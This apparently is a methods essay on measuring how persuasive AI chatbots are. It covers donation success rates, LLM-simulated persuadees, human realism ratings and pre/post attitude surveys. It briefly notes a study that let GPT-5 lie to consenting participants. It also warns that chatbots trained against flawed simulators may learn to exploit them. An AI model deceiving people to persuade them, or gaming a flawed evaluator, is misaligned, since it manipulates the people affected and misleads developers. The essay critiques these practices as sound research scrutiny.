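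Stopping at the first yes also gives the judge a chance to record a false success on every turn. Suppose it wrongly labels an unwilling persuadee "donation" on 3% of turns, and its errors are independent. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Real errors are probably not independent, since the judge sees the same persona every time, but a small error rate per turn can still produce a much larger one per dialogue.

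Once a dialogue is counted as a success, rightly or wrongly, it stays one, so a higher turn limit can only raise the success rate or leave it unchanged. Deng and colleagues make the limit explicit by writing the rate as SR@*t*, the share of dialogues that succeed within *t* turns. They allowed eight turns, while Nozue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues allowed ten. A higher limit also raises the average number of turns, because failed dialogues run to the limit. With a limit of 20 and the same 166 successes, Simple's average would rise from 7.4 turns to 11.9.

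The stopping rule also interferes with the foot-in-the-door technique, which made up 24% of the strategies that ProCoT-rich-desc used. The technique starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one, but if the persuadee agrees to the small request, the dialogue ends before the chatbot can make the larger one.

Nozue and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate counts a $1 donation the same as a $100 donation. Recording the amount would help, but averaging it over donors alone creates a selection problem similar to the one with AII. Suppose one chatbot persuades 10 of 100 people to give $10 each, and another gets the same ten gifts plus $1 from each of 40 more people. The second raises $140 instead of $100, but its average per donor is $2.80 instead of $10. The average over everyone, counting non-donors as zero, ranks the chatbots correctly by money raised.

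*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on whether AI literacy training changes how people respond to persuasion, reports the success rate and, separately, how much payers gave. Payers in the trained group gave more than payers in the control group in a donation scenario, but less in a scenario called MakeMePay. Neither difference alone shows whether the training changed how much people gave or which people chose to give.

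### The missing baseline

All five of Nozue and colleagues' chatbots, including Simple, tried to raise money, so none served as a control and nobody can calculate their persuasive effects. If a neutral chat had led all 129 keen persuadees and nobody else to say yes, the baseline would be 43%, and the persuasive effect would be 12 percentage points for Simple and 40 for ProCoT-rich-desc.

Moore and colleagues' study of agreement with debating propositions included a control condition in which people discussed a non-political subject unrelated to the proposition they were rating. A donation test could do the same by having a chatbot discuss a subject other than donating with the same 300 simulated persuadees before the judge asks its usual question. Nozue and colleagues put the cost of running Simple at about $0.001 per turn, so 300 neutral dialogues of ten turns would cost roughly $3.

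### The same test in English

The results so far come from dialogues in Japanese. Every chatbot's success rate fell when Nozue and colleagues repeated the test in English. The table gives the rates in both languages, the number of successes among the 171 persuadees who were not keen at the start, and the English AII, calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot | Success, Japanese | Success, English | Not keen, Japanese | Not keen, English | AII, English |
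|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55.3% | 43.7% | 43 | 15 | 0.17 |
| ProCoT-p4g | 76.0% | 51.3% | 100 | 33 | 0.19 |
| ProCoT-p4g-desc | 70.7% | 43.7% | 86 | 18 | 0.31 |
| ProCoT-rich | 83.0% | 51.0% | 120 | 36 | 0.21 |
| ProCoT-rich-desc | 83.3% | 60.3% | 124 | 55 | 0.18 |

ProCoT-rich-desc succeeded with 126 of the 129 keen persuadees in each language. Its total successes fell from 250 to 181 entirely because it persuaded fewer of those who were undecided or unwilling. The English test also shows the problem with AII again, since ProCoT-p4g-desc has the highest AII of the five but ties with Simple for the lowest success rate.

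Some of the differences between chatbots also varied by language. When neither list came with descriptions, the chatbot with 31 strategies had a success rate 7 points higher than the one with ten in Japanese, but in English the two succeeded in 153 and 154 dialogues. Adding descriptions to the longer list made almost no difference in Japanese but raised the success rate by 9 points in English.

Nozue and colleagues suggest that the simulated persuadees are more receptive in Japanese. The chatbots may also write more persuasively in Japanese, or the judge may read a polite Japanese reply as a firmer promise. Researchers could test the last explanation by translating the Japanese transcripts into English and having the judge score them again. If many "donation" labels disappeared, the scoring would explain part of the difference between languages.

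### What to report with a success rate

A reader can interpret a success rate, and compare it with others, if the researchers also report:

- the exact rule for success, and how the rate changes under a stricter or looser one
- the model, instructions and language of the simulated persuadees
- the number of dialogues and successes at each starting level, with margins of error
- the success rate after each turn up to the limit, and the share of promises that still stand at the end
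- the result for the same kinds of persuadees after a neutral conversation
- the average amount promised, counting those who promise nothing as zero
- a table of starting and final intention levels for every dialogue, including the successful ones.

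## Simulated persuadees and how closely they behave like people

Success rates on the same donation task vary widely between research teams, partly because the teams built different simulated persuadees. How easily a simulated persuadee gives in depends largely on the instructions it receives.

### Building a simulated persuadee

Nozue and colleagues built their simulated persuadee in a typical way. Before each reply, GPT-4o receives a prompt with the persona, the starting willingness and the conversation so far. The judge also sees these three things. The prompt also instructs GPT-4o to stay in character, act as if it knows little about Save the Children and donate if convinced. GPT-4o answers in one short sentence, the chatbot responds, and the process repeats.

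The persona keeps only part of what the 2019 fundraising study recorded about each real participant. The study scored participants on five personality traits, but Nozue and colleagues kept only the name of each person's highest-scoring trait. Someone who scored slightly higher on agreeableness than on any other trait therefore gets the same label as someone who scored far higher on it. The persona also leaves out what the participant donated in 2019.

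Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose planning system reached a 100% success rate, built their personas from less information. Each persona combines one of five personality traits with one of four decision-making styles. That allows only 20 combinations for 300 persuadees, so most of the variety among them comes from details that GPT-5 made up.

A simulated persuadee can also have no fixed persona. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) had a small language model, Mistral 7B, write the persuadee's replies from the conversation so far. They used 1,000 simulated dialogues to help train a fundraising chatbot. In one example from the paper, the persuadee raises no doubts and responds to a compliment by offering to donate. When the chatbot asks how much, the persuadee replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for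 you today?" This is something the fundraiser would say, but the system labels it as the persuadee naming an amount. Zeng and colleagues warn that their simulator may give unrealistic responses, and that they evaluated the chatbot with predicted rewards instead of human feedback.

### How instructions can decide the result

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' donation prompt, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study, starts the persuadee with little willingness to donate and suggests ways to resist. Seven of the nine responses it lists are ways to resist, but it also includes an instruction to donate if convinced.

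People don't always follow that rule. Someone can believe in a charity and still keep the money, as the broken promises in the 2019 study suggest. A simulated persuadee has no money to lose, so once it is convinced, it has little reason to refuse other than its persona.

Nozue and colleagues' prompt has the same rule. The persuadee in their failed dialogue was also just following instructions when it said it knew little about the charity.

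Nozue and colleagues dropped the resistance instructions, so how much a simulated persuadee objects depends on GPT-4o's own tendencies. They did not compare this with how much people object. Their simplest chatbot succeeded 55% of the time, close to the 54% of real persuadees who donated in 2019, but the match means little because a different share of keen personas would have produced a different rate.

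Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In Chen and colleagues' study of the ChangeMyView forum, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies (calculated from its published error rates) when prompted to play the original poster, but about 20% when prompted to predict the poster's reaction as an observer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' system chooses its strategy by rehearsing the conversation with a simulated persuadee that has the same description as the one it is trying to persuade. A fundraiser could not rehearse with a copy of a real donor in this way. Increasing the number of rehearsal rounds from 5 to 20 raised the success rate from 75% to 97.5%, so the rate partly measures how well the system can search for whatever persuades that simulation.

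### One model in both roles

Nozue and colleagues used GPT-4o as both persuader and persuadee. They acknowledge that this could bias the results. A model may write the kind of argument it tends to accept. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used the same models in both roles.

All five of Nozue and colleagues' chatbots ran on GPT-4o, so the bias could raise every success rate without changing the chatbots' ranking. It could also change the ranking by favouring strategies that work unusually well on GPT-4o.

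Researchers could measure the bias by having two models, A and B, each try to persuade both a persuadee played by A and one played by B:

same-model advantage = ½ × [(A persuading A − B persuading A) + (B persuading B − A persuading B)]

Each term is a success rate. Each pair of round brackets compares two persuaders on the same persuadee, so it doesn't matter if one persuadee is more stubborn. Adding the two results cancels any difference in the persuaders' general skill.

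Using different models would not remove biases that most models share, such as those behind the similar answers in Chen and colleagues' study.

### How people's opinions move during a conversation

To tell whether a simulation is realistic, researchers need to know how people respond as a conversation unfolds. Moore, Goodman and colleagues collected this information with PersuasionTrace, an online platform where people discuss a proposition with GPT-5. One proposition is "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message from GPT-5 and at the end. GPT-5 argues for the proposition if the first rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The measure of persuasion is:

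change = (final rating − first rating) × *s*

Here *s* is 1 when GPT-5 argues for the proposition and −1 when it argues against it, so a positive change is always toward the side GPT-5 argues for.

The researchers sorted 84 people who had discussed the social media proposition into two groups by how their ratings moved. The 44 people in one group barely changed their minds, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back and settled. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which is typical of neither group.

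The division is sharp partly because the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, which it would have done in almost any data. Moore and colleagues note that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall. People who agreed more strongly at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because their agreement had more room to drop when GPT-5 argued against them.

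Even so, simulations can try to reproduce patterns in the ratings that a single before-and-after difference would hide. A realistic set of simulated persuadees should include many whose ratings hardly change, and some whose ratings change early and then go partway back.

### A persuadee with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee that stores its beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network, which links them so that the probability of one depends on the others. The network for the social media proposition includes the belief that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans. If that belief becomes more probable, so does the proposition.

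Each turn has three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into at most five claims. It scores each claim's direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility.
2. A formula adjusts the probabilities of the relevant beliefs, and the network carries the changes through to the proposition.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

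In the second step, a claim that supports the persuader's goal multiplies the odds of a belief by:

factor = 1 + *f* × *u*

The direction *u* runs from 0 for a neutral claim to 1 for a fully supportive one. The force *f* depends on the claim's relevance and on whether it uses the kind of appeal that the persona responds to. If *f* is 0.25 and *u* is 0.8, the claim multiplies the odds of a belief by 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to about 55%. A claim that works against the goal divides the odds by a similar factor.

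Language models generated the networks. Gemini 3 Flash proposed four related beliefs for each proposition, and a version of Llama estimated how likely an American adult was to hold each combination of them. The formula makes the updating orderly, but people may not connect these beliefs in the same way.

Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian persuadee with a plain language model and with a model that was given the related beliefs but no updating formula.

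| Measure | Plain model | Model shown related beliefs | Bayesian persuadee | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score, 0 to 100 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Replay error, lower is better | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 | 0.1507 |
| Gap between arguing for and against, lower is better | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | Not tested |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | Not tested |
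| Naive persuader's rank among six | 2nd | 1st | 6th | Not tested |

#### Human-likeness and replay error

The human-likeness scores support the Bayesian persuadee less strongly than they appear to. They came from a model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the turn-by-turn ratings, and scored how human the persuadee seemed. A smaller related model, GPT-5.4-mini, had written the Bayesian persuadee's replies. A transcript can also look natural even if the persuadee doesn't change its mind when a person would.

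The replay test addresses that second question more directly. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and ran the conversation again. They then compared the simulator's final beliefs, and how far those beliefs had moved, with those of a real person who had started from a similar position. The figure for people measures how well one person's outcome matches another's.

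On this test, the three simulators predict people's beliefs with almost equal accuracy, despite the 17-point gap in human-likeness. The Bayesian persuadee leads the plain model by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and Moore and colleagues treat this lead as a pilot signal.

All three simulators had lower errors than people did, but a simulator can achieve this without behaving like a person. Suppose equal numbers of people shift by 0, 20 and 40 points. A simulator that always shifts by 20 would be wrong by about 13 points on average, while two people chosen at random would differ by about 18. The simulator would have the lower error even though its responses never vary, so researchers should also check whether simulated persuadees vary as much as people do.

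#### The naive persuader

Moore and colleagues also tested the simulators with a naive persuader, which makes no arguments. It repeats one sentence on every turn, stating either that the proposition is true or that it is false. The extra movement in the table is the average change with the naive persuader minus the average change with GPT-5.

The naive persuader moved the plain model 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the model's agreement stayed at about 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments but reached 92 after the naive persuader's repeated sentence. The naive persuader moved the Bayesian persuadee 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did.

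This is good evidence of a fault in the plain model, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian persuadee is realistic. Much of the resistance is built into the design, because the scoring instructions don't count mere assertions as logic and the formula reduces the effect of claims with little rhetorical force. The researchers didn't test the naive persuader on people. People would probably resist it too, but nobody knows how much.

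The choice of simulator also changes which persuader seems best. Moore and colleagues ranked the naive persuader, which repeats one sentence, alongside five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader beat four of the five models when the persuadee was the plain model, but came last with the Bayesian persuadee. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian persuadee than with the other two.

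The side a persuader takes can also affect the result. When the model that was given the related beliefs started at 1% agreement that felons should regain the vote, arguments in favour raised its agreement to 93%. When it started at 99%, arguments against had no effect. A developer who tested only one side could conclude that the persuader was highly effective or completely ineffective, depending on the side tested.

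### Which arguments change a model's mind

Chen and colleagues compared models with real ChangeMyView posters and found that the models differ in how readily they give in and in what convinces them. Half of the replies had changed the real poster's view. When the models played the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. Each model misjudged whether a reply had changed the real poster's view about 45% of the time, so switching models would greatly change the success rate without making the persuadee more accurate.

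Longer replies and replies with links were more convincing to both people and models. When a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, people were more likely to change their view, but models were less likely to. Confident wording made replies more convincing to people but made no clear difference to models. Combinations that included an appeal to credibility had more influence on models than on people.

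Replies that relied on emotion alone changed 42% of people's views but 24% of the models'. These replies made up 1% of the sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These differences matter most when developers use simulated persuadees to improve a chatbot. The chatbot could learn to repeat people's own words and stress its credentials, when a new argument would work better on a person. However, the comparison covers only single replies and models without personas, so a detailed persona might reduce the differences.

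### Personas with a history

A recent benchmark gives persuadees much fuller personas. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, argue that a list of beliefs and desires does not show what would change someone's mind. In their example, two people think camping is exhausting, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person, but the second needs somebody else to organise the trip.

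The benchmark has 1,000 model-written personas, five for each of 200 factual topics. Each persona's background describes past experiences, trusted sources and the kind of evidence that could change their view. A dialogue succeeds only if the persuadee explicitly accepts the target view with no conditions left unmet.

The fuller backgrounds made the persuadees more consistent. In one test, the background supported 85% of what they said about their own lives, compared with 63% when they were given only a basic identity and an initial opinion. They also used about four personal reasons per conversation to judge arguments, up from two. The language model DeepSeek played both speakers and scored the results. These figures measure how closely the persuadees followed their scripts rather than how closely they resembled people.

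Persuasion was also much harder, with success rates of 5% to 49%, compared with 65% to 100% on three other benchmarks. But Zhuang and colleagues used each benchmark's own rules for role-playing and success, so the strict rule may explain part of the gap. The persuadees' stubbornness does not show that they were realistic, because the researchers did not measure how often real people with similar histories would change their minds. Three students rated the transcripts, but they judged how the persuadees expressed their reasons.

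DeepSeek was the persuader throughout, and the researchers varied which model played both the persuadee and the judge:

| Persuasion method | DeepSeek | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 19.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% |
| Planning from inferred beliefs and desires | 21.5% | 34.5% | 6.1% |
| Adapting to estimates of the persuadee's stance | 37.4% | 48.9% | 10.0% |

For each method, the highest success rate among the three persuadees is at least about five times the lowest, but the methods rank in the same order with all three. This is more encouraging than Moore and colleagues' rankings, although the persuadees all received the same backgrounds and may share the same biases. DeepSeek was more successful at persuading GPT-5 nano than at persuading itself, so any advantage from using the same model in both roles was too small to outweigh the other differences between the models.

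Simulated persuadees' intentions may also be easier to infer than real people's. Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how openly persuadees described their thoughts and feelings, on a scale from 1 to 10. Real persuadees from the 2019 study averaged 4.0, the new personas 5.0 and those from an older benchmark 5.6. A judge that infers intention well from simulated dialogues could therefore do worse with real people.

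### What simulations are still good for

Simulating persuadees costs less than experimenting with people. Nozue and colleagues ran 3,000 dialogues across two languages, and their most elaborate chatbot cost about half a cent per turn, while Moore and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 for a single text conversation. Researchers can also reset a simulated persuadee's memory and observe it both with and without persuasion, which is impossible with a person. They can also test manipulative tactics without deceiving anyone. Moore and colleagues' instructions allowed GPT-5 to lie to participants, who had agreed to take part and learned the details afterwards.

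These advantages make simulation well suited to finding a chatbot's faults before people use it. A developer can check whether the chatbot repeats itself, ignores a refusal or argues against its assigned position. These checks depend mostly on what the chatbot does, so they remain useful even if the simulated persuadee is only roughly realistic.

Simulation can also help researchers choose which versions to test on people. A simulated ranking of versions is more trustworthy if it holds across persuadees built in different ways and played by different models. Researchers should also include a naive persuader, and if it does well, they should not use that simulator for other comparisons. Small differences between versions still need testing with people, because a bias shared by all the simulated persuadees could produce the same ranking each time.

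The success rates don't forecast how many people would donate or change their minds, because they depend too much on the model, the starting willingness and the wording of the prompt. The same caution applies to Nozue and colleagues' conclusion that their strategies work particularly well on reluctant people. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and they call experiments with human participants essential for testing it.

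Training a chatbot against simulated persuadees is their riskiest use, because training rewards any tactic that works on the simulation, even one that works only because the simulation is flawed. A chatbot trained against the plain model in Moore and colleagues' study, for example, could learn to repeat one sentence. Developers who train this way need to test the chatbot regularly on people who had no part in building the simulator, to find out whether it is becoming more persuasive or only better at exploiting the simulation.

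## Human ratings of realism

Another way to check a simulation is to ask people how real its dialogues look. Nozue and colleagues had two annotators rate how closely dialogues from their best-performing chatbot, ProCoT-rich-desc, resembled natural human conversation. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5, and Nozue and colleagues conclude that the annotators generally found the dialogues natural and plausible. But "natural" can mean several things, and a dialogue may be realistic in only some of those senses.

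### Four meanings of realism

In the failed dialogue from the Japanese test, for example, the persuadee twice turns down a request for $1 because money is tight.

| Question | Answer for this dialogue |
|---|---|
| Do the sentences sound natural? | Yes. A person could easily have typed any of the replies. |
| Does the persuadee fit the persona? | Probably. They almost certainly started as an explicit non-donor, and they keep refusing. But if the persona has a high income, being unable to afford $1 is odd. |
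| Could two people have had this exchange? | Possibly, but the chatbot asks for the same dollar again without responding to the worry about money. |
| Does the situation resemble one in life? | Not closely. The persuadee cannot walk away, and both speakers have instructions to write one short sentence at a time. |

Raters also need different information for each question. They can judge a sentence on its own, but they need the persona to judge whether the persuadee fits it, and the whole transcript to judge the exchange. The last question is mostly about the design of the test, so a better language model would not change the answer. Even a favorable answer would not show that the results apply to ordinary life.

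### One rating for two speakers

Nozue and colleagues asked a single question that could cover all four. Two annotators independently rated 300 dialogues each from 1 ("very unrealistic") to 5 ("very realistic"), for a total of 600 ratings.

GPT-4o wrote both sides of every dialogue, so the score describes a particular pairing of chatbot and simulated persuadee. An annotator might give a low rating because of either speaker, or because their replies don't fit together. The annotators' comments suggest the chatbot was at least part of the problem. They said it pushed suggestions without enough empathy or regard for the persuadee's point of view. They also disliked the repetition of similar expressions. The persuadee alone might have scored higher than 3.73, but nobody rated the speakers separately.

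The annotators may have partly rated how well the chatbot did its job. The complaint about empathy may not be about realism, since human fundraisers can also be pushy or tactless.

We also can't easily tell whether 3.73 is a good score, because the annotators rated the realism of only one chatbot and saw no conversations between people. The researchers could have mixed in human conversations from the 2019 fundraising study. The chatbot's score would be excellent if those had scored 3.8, but poor if they had scored 4.8. Human conversations don't always get full marks; in Moore and colleagues' study, the model judge gave them 80 out of 100.

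The average also doesn't show how much the ratings varied. If 73% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 3, the average would be 3.73, and nearly every dialogue would be acceptable. About 68% fives and 32% ones would give the same average, but almost a third of the ratings would be the worst possible. The two annotators could also have disagreed widely, with one averaging 4.20 and the other 3.26. Nozue and colleagues report no agreement statistic for realism. Their kappa of 0.375 measures agreement on a separate task, choosing the more persuasive of two responses.

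The annotators came from Tohoku University and PKSHA Technology, where the researchers work. Outside raters would provide stronger evidence, although the shared affiliation doesn't show that the annotators were biased.

### Ratings by people in the conversation

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, collected separate ratings for each speaker. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to chat with a GPT-4.1 persuader about eating regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second AI character, Yuu, joined the conversation as another person to be persuaded. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of these conditions Yuu agreed with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in the other Yuu never agreed.

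After the chat, participants saw every message again and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was natural. The average rating was above 4 for both AI speakers in every condition. Rating each message can show which speaker caused a problem and when. However, the chat window marked both AI speakers with robot icons, so participants may have judged whether the messages were natural for a chatbot. Each participant also rated only their own conversation, so researchers cannot calculate agreement between raters.

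Despite the high ratings, the versions differed in how persuasive they were. Among people who first made small talk with Yuu, attitudes toward healthy eating improved 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu agreed than when Yuu did not.

In individual conversations, messages could also seem natural without being persuasive. One participant rated all the persuader's messages 4 or 5 for naturalness but rated their own acceptance 1, the lowest score, at every turn. This person objected to each suggestion, saying for example that frozen vegetables don't taste good.

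In another conversation, Yuu said that a slice of bread was all it could manage in the morning, then decided one turn later that it could add something to the bread. The participant rated Yuu's doubts 5 for naturalness but gave a 2 to all three messages after the change of mind. Those messages are fluent, so the participant was probably reacting to how suddenly Yuu gave in. Yet the participant's own acceptance jumped from 1 to 5 between the third and fourth turns. People may find a sudden change of mind unnatural in a transcript even though they sometimes report one themselves.

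### Judging a persuadee's reasons

Zhuang and colleagues, whose persuadees had detailed personal histories, asked raters more specific questions. Three computer science graduate students each rated 400 dialogues, half from the new benchmark and half from an older one called CToMPersu, without knowing which was which. They scored six statements from 1 to 7. Two were about whether the persuadee's personal reasons were recognisable, two about whether those reasons shaped the replies, and two about whether the persuadee explained them at the right time and in the right detail.

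The new benchmark scored higher on all six ratings, but by very different amounts, which a single realism score would not have shown. It averaged 6.73 against 5.73 on whether the reasons related to the person's circumstances, and 6.34 against 6.25 on the timing of explanations.

These statements mostly test whether the persuadee fits a coherent persona, and a persuadee with a higher score is not always more lifelike. Real people often leave their reasons unsaid, and the 2019 persuadees scored lower for openness about their thoughts than those in either benchmark. A persuadee whose reasons are very easy to identify could therefore be less realistic. The students did not rate any human dialogues, so we can't tell from their scores whether this happened.

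The three studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Nozue and colleagues | Sasaki and Inaba | Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 annotators | 480 participants | 3 graduate students |
| Material | 300 dialogues each | Each participant's own chat | 400 dialogues each |
| Question | Resemblance to human conversation | Naturalness of each message | Six statements about reasons |
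| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Average | 3.73 | Above 4 | 5.98 to 6.82 for the new benchmark |
| Agreement between raters | Not reported for realism | Cannot be calculated | Not reported |
| Conversations between people | None | None | None |

The raters in the two studies answered different questions, so the average ratings don't show that Sasaki and Inaba's chatbots were more realistic than those of Nozue and colleagues.

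### A better rating study

A stronger study would include human conversations and vary the two speakers separately. Raters would read four kinds of dialogue, with either a person or a chatbot as persuader and either a person or a simulation as persuadee. Suppose the average ratings were:

| | Human persuadee | Simulated persuadee |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Chatbot persuader | 4.0 | 3.7 |

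Replacing the human persuadee with a simulation would lower the rating by 0.2 or 0.3, and replacing the human persuader with a chatbot would lower it by 0.4 or 0.5. The researchers would then know that the chatbot needed more work than the simulation.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to individuals, includes part of this design. The same persuader model talked to people and to simulations built from those people's self-descriptions. A model judged the persuader's performance and gave similar scores in both cases, but these scores do not show whether a reader would mistake the simulations for the people.

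The human conversations should match the simulated ones in length and format. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, a model judge scored simulated users higher on average than the reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772). The researchers attribute part of the gap to length, because the simulated conversations usually had more turns and the scoring instructions favoured sustained follow-up. For the donation task, the human pairs should also write one short sentence at a time.

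Raters should not know who wrote each dialogue, and they should answer separate questions about the language, the persona, the exchange and the situation. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, comes close to this by having two annotators score human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal separately. In another test, four annotators read 300 conversations with an education chatbot, 75 of which involved real customers, and labelled each user as human, bot or unsure.

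Researchers need to report such labels separately for real and simulated conversations, because the totals do not show whether annotators mistook the simulator for a person. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators read 50 pairs of conversations, each pair containing one with a person and one with a simulator. They labelled 48% "human", 32% "simulator" and 20% "cannot identify". If half the conversations are real, annotators who identify every one correctly will label 50% "human", but so, on average, will annotators who choose between "human" and "simulator" at random.

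Several raters should score the same dialogues, and researchers should report agreement for each question and how often raters gave each score. If nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, raters will often agree by chance, and a statistic that corrects for chance can be low even when raters never differ by more than a point.

Even careful raters can miss a problem that appears only across many dialogues, such as simulated users being agreeable too often. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with real ones in 1,000 conversations where people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing users with personas suited to each task, wrote 2,102 over the same average number of turns. Simulated users also tended to give more positive feedback and reveal more about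 themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, likewise found the simulators too cooperative and too similar in style. Neither study was about persuasion, but overly agreeable simulated users would inflate the measured success rate of persuasion attempts.

### Natural transcripts and changes of mind

A dialogue could pass all these tests and still show a change of mind that the real person would not have had. One of Zhuang and colleagues' personas, Troy, keeps a small telescope and thinks recent global warming is a delayed effect of the sun. The researchers ran his conversation twice with the same opening argument, that trends in solar activity don't match recent warming.

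In the run without his background, Troy is immediately willing to correct what he has told others. With the background, he objects that a delay could explain the mismatch. He gives in only after the persuader points out that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which doesn't fit his theory.

A rater could reasonably give both transcripts full marks for realism, but the opening argument works on Troy in only one of them. The second response is more interesting and fits his background better, but it could still be a wrong prediction. A real amateur astronomer with the same theory might distrust the temperature data, or agree just to end the conversation. Moore and colleagues' replay test is another reason for caution, because simulators with very different human-likeness scores predicted people's final beliefs about equally well.

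The same problem affects success rates. Nozue and colleagues' best-performing chatbot persuaded 31 of the 62 explicit non-donors in Japanese but only 14 in English, although the personas and starting intentions were the same. Suppose that only six of 62 comparable real people would agree to donate. Each of the 31 successful Japanese dialogues could still look like a conversation with one of those six, so a rater could give all 31 a 5. The error would be in the number of personas who agreed, which a rater can't see from any single transcript.

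## Measuring attitudes before and after a conversation

Survey experiments avoid the need for raters by asking people for their own opinions before and after a conversation.

### One participant in a standard experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments with debaters and canvassers have a typical design. A participant answers three questions about a policy stance on scales from 0 to 100, and the average is their initial attitude score. After two to ten turns of typed conversation with a randomly assigned persuader or neutral chatbot, the participant answers the same questions again. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

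The stances were fixed before anyone answered, so the persuader argues for the same side whether a participant first answers 15 or 90. Participants do not learn whether they are talking to a person or an AI.

### From answers to an effect

The simplest estimate of the persuasive effect is the difference in average final answers between the persuasion and control groups. A second estimate compares the average change in the two groups. A third comes from a regression, which finds the equation that best fits everyone's answers:

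final answer = *a* + *b* × first answer + effect × group

Here group is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for people in the control group. An invented example with four people in each group shows how the estimates can differ:

| | Persuasion group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| Final answers | 32, 50, 68, 86 | 32, 50, 68, 86 |
| Average first answer | 50 | 60 |
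| Average final answer | 59 | 59 |

The final averages are equal, so the first estimate is zero. But the persuasion group rose by 9 points while the control group fell by 1, so the second estimate is 10. The regression gives 9. In both groups, each extra point on the first answer goes with 0.9 extra points on the final one, so the control group's 10-point head start is worth 9 points at the end:

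effect = (59 − 59) − 0.9 × (50 − 60) = 9

With hundreds of people in each group, one group is very unlikely to start that far ahead, and the three estimates are similar. Hackenburg and colleagues use the regression, with extra terms for the issue and for each persuader and participant, because many people took part more than once.

### Why researchers ask the question first

People's opinions usually differ from one another far more than a conversation moves them, and this variation makes a small effect hard to see. The first answer accounts for most of it. If answers are equally spread out both times and the correlation between them is *r*, the number of people needed for a given precision is proportional to:

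- 1, using final answers only
- 2 × (1 − *r*), using changes
- 1 − *r*², using the regression.

The table shows how many people each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 people who answer only at the end.

| Correlation between answers | Final answers only | Changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 190 |

Subtracting the first answer from the last makes the estimate less precise than using the last answer alone if the correlation between the two answers is below 0.5, because it adds the error in the first answer to the error in the last. Regression on the first answer avoids this by giving that answer less weight when it is a weaker predictor of the last.

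In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans place themselves on a scale from Kamala Harris (0) to Donald Trump (100) before and after a chat with an AI that argued for one of them. Final answers differed by 2.9 points depending on which candidate the AI supported, with a standard error of 0.44. The first answer accounted for nearly all of the 93.8% of variation in final answers that the regression explained. Without it, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points (calculated from the published figures), too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

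People who are asked about their attitudes before a conversation may stick to their first answer afterwards to seem consistent. In *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment on spoken conversations about feminism, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this by asking only one question on the subject beforehand and placing it among questions on social media and climate change.

### Regression to the mean

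Some people change their answers because of news, further thought or a careless click, so a change between the two answers does not show that the conversation caused it. Random errors can also look like persuasion if the persuader always argues against the participant's first answer.

Suppose each answer is a person's settled view plus a random error, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The answers then have only the settled view in common, and the correlation *r* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from settled views. It is also the slope of the line that best predicts the second answer from the first:

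expected second answer = mean + *r* × (first answer − mean)

With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.9, someone who first answers 80 has an expected second answer of:

50 + 0.9 × (80 − 50) = 77

This is regression to the mean. When most people hold views nearer the middle, more of those who answer 80 have given a number above their true view than below it, and they are unlikely to repeat the error. By the same formula, someone who answers 20 is expected to answer 23 the second time.

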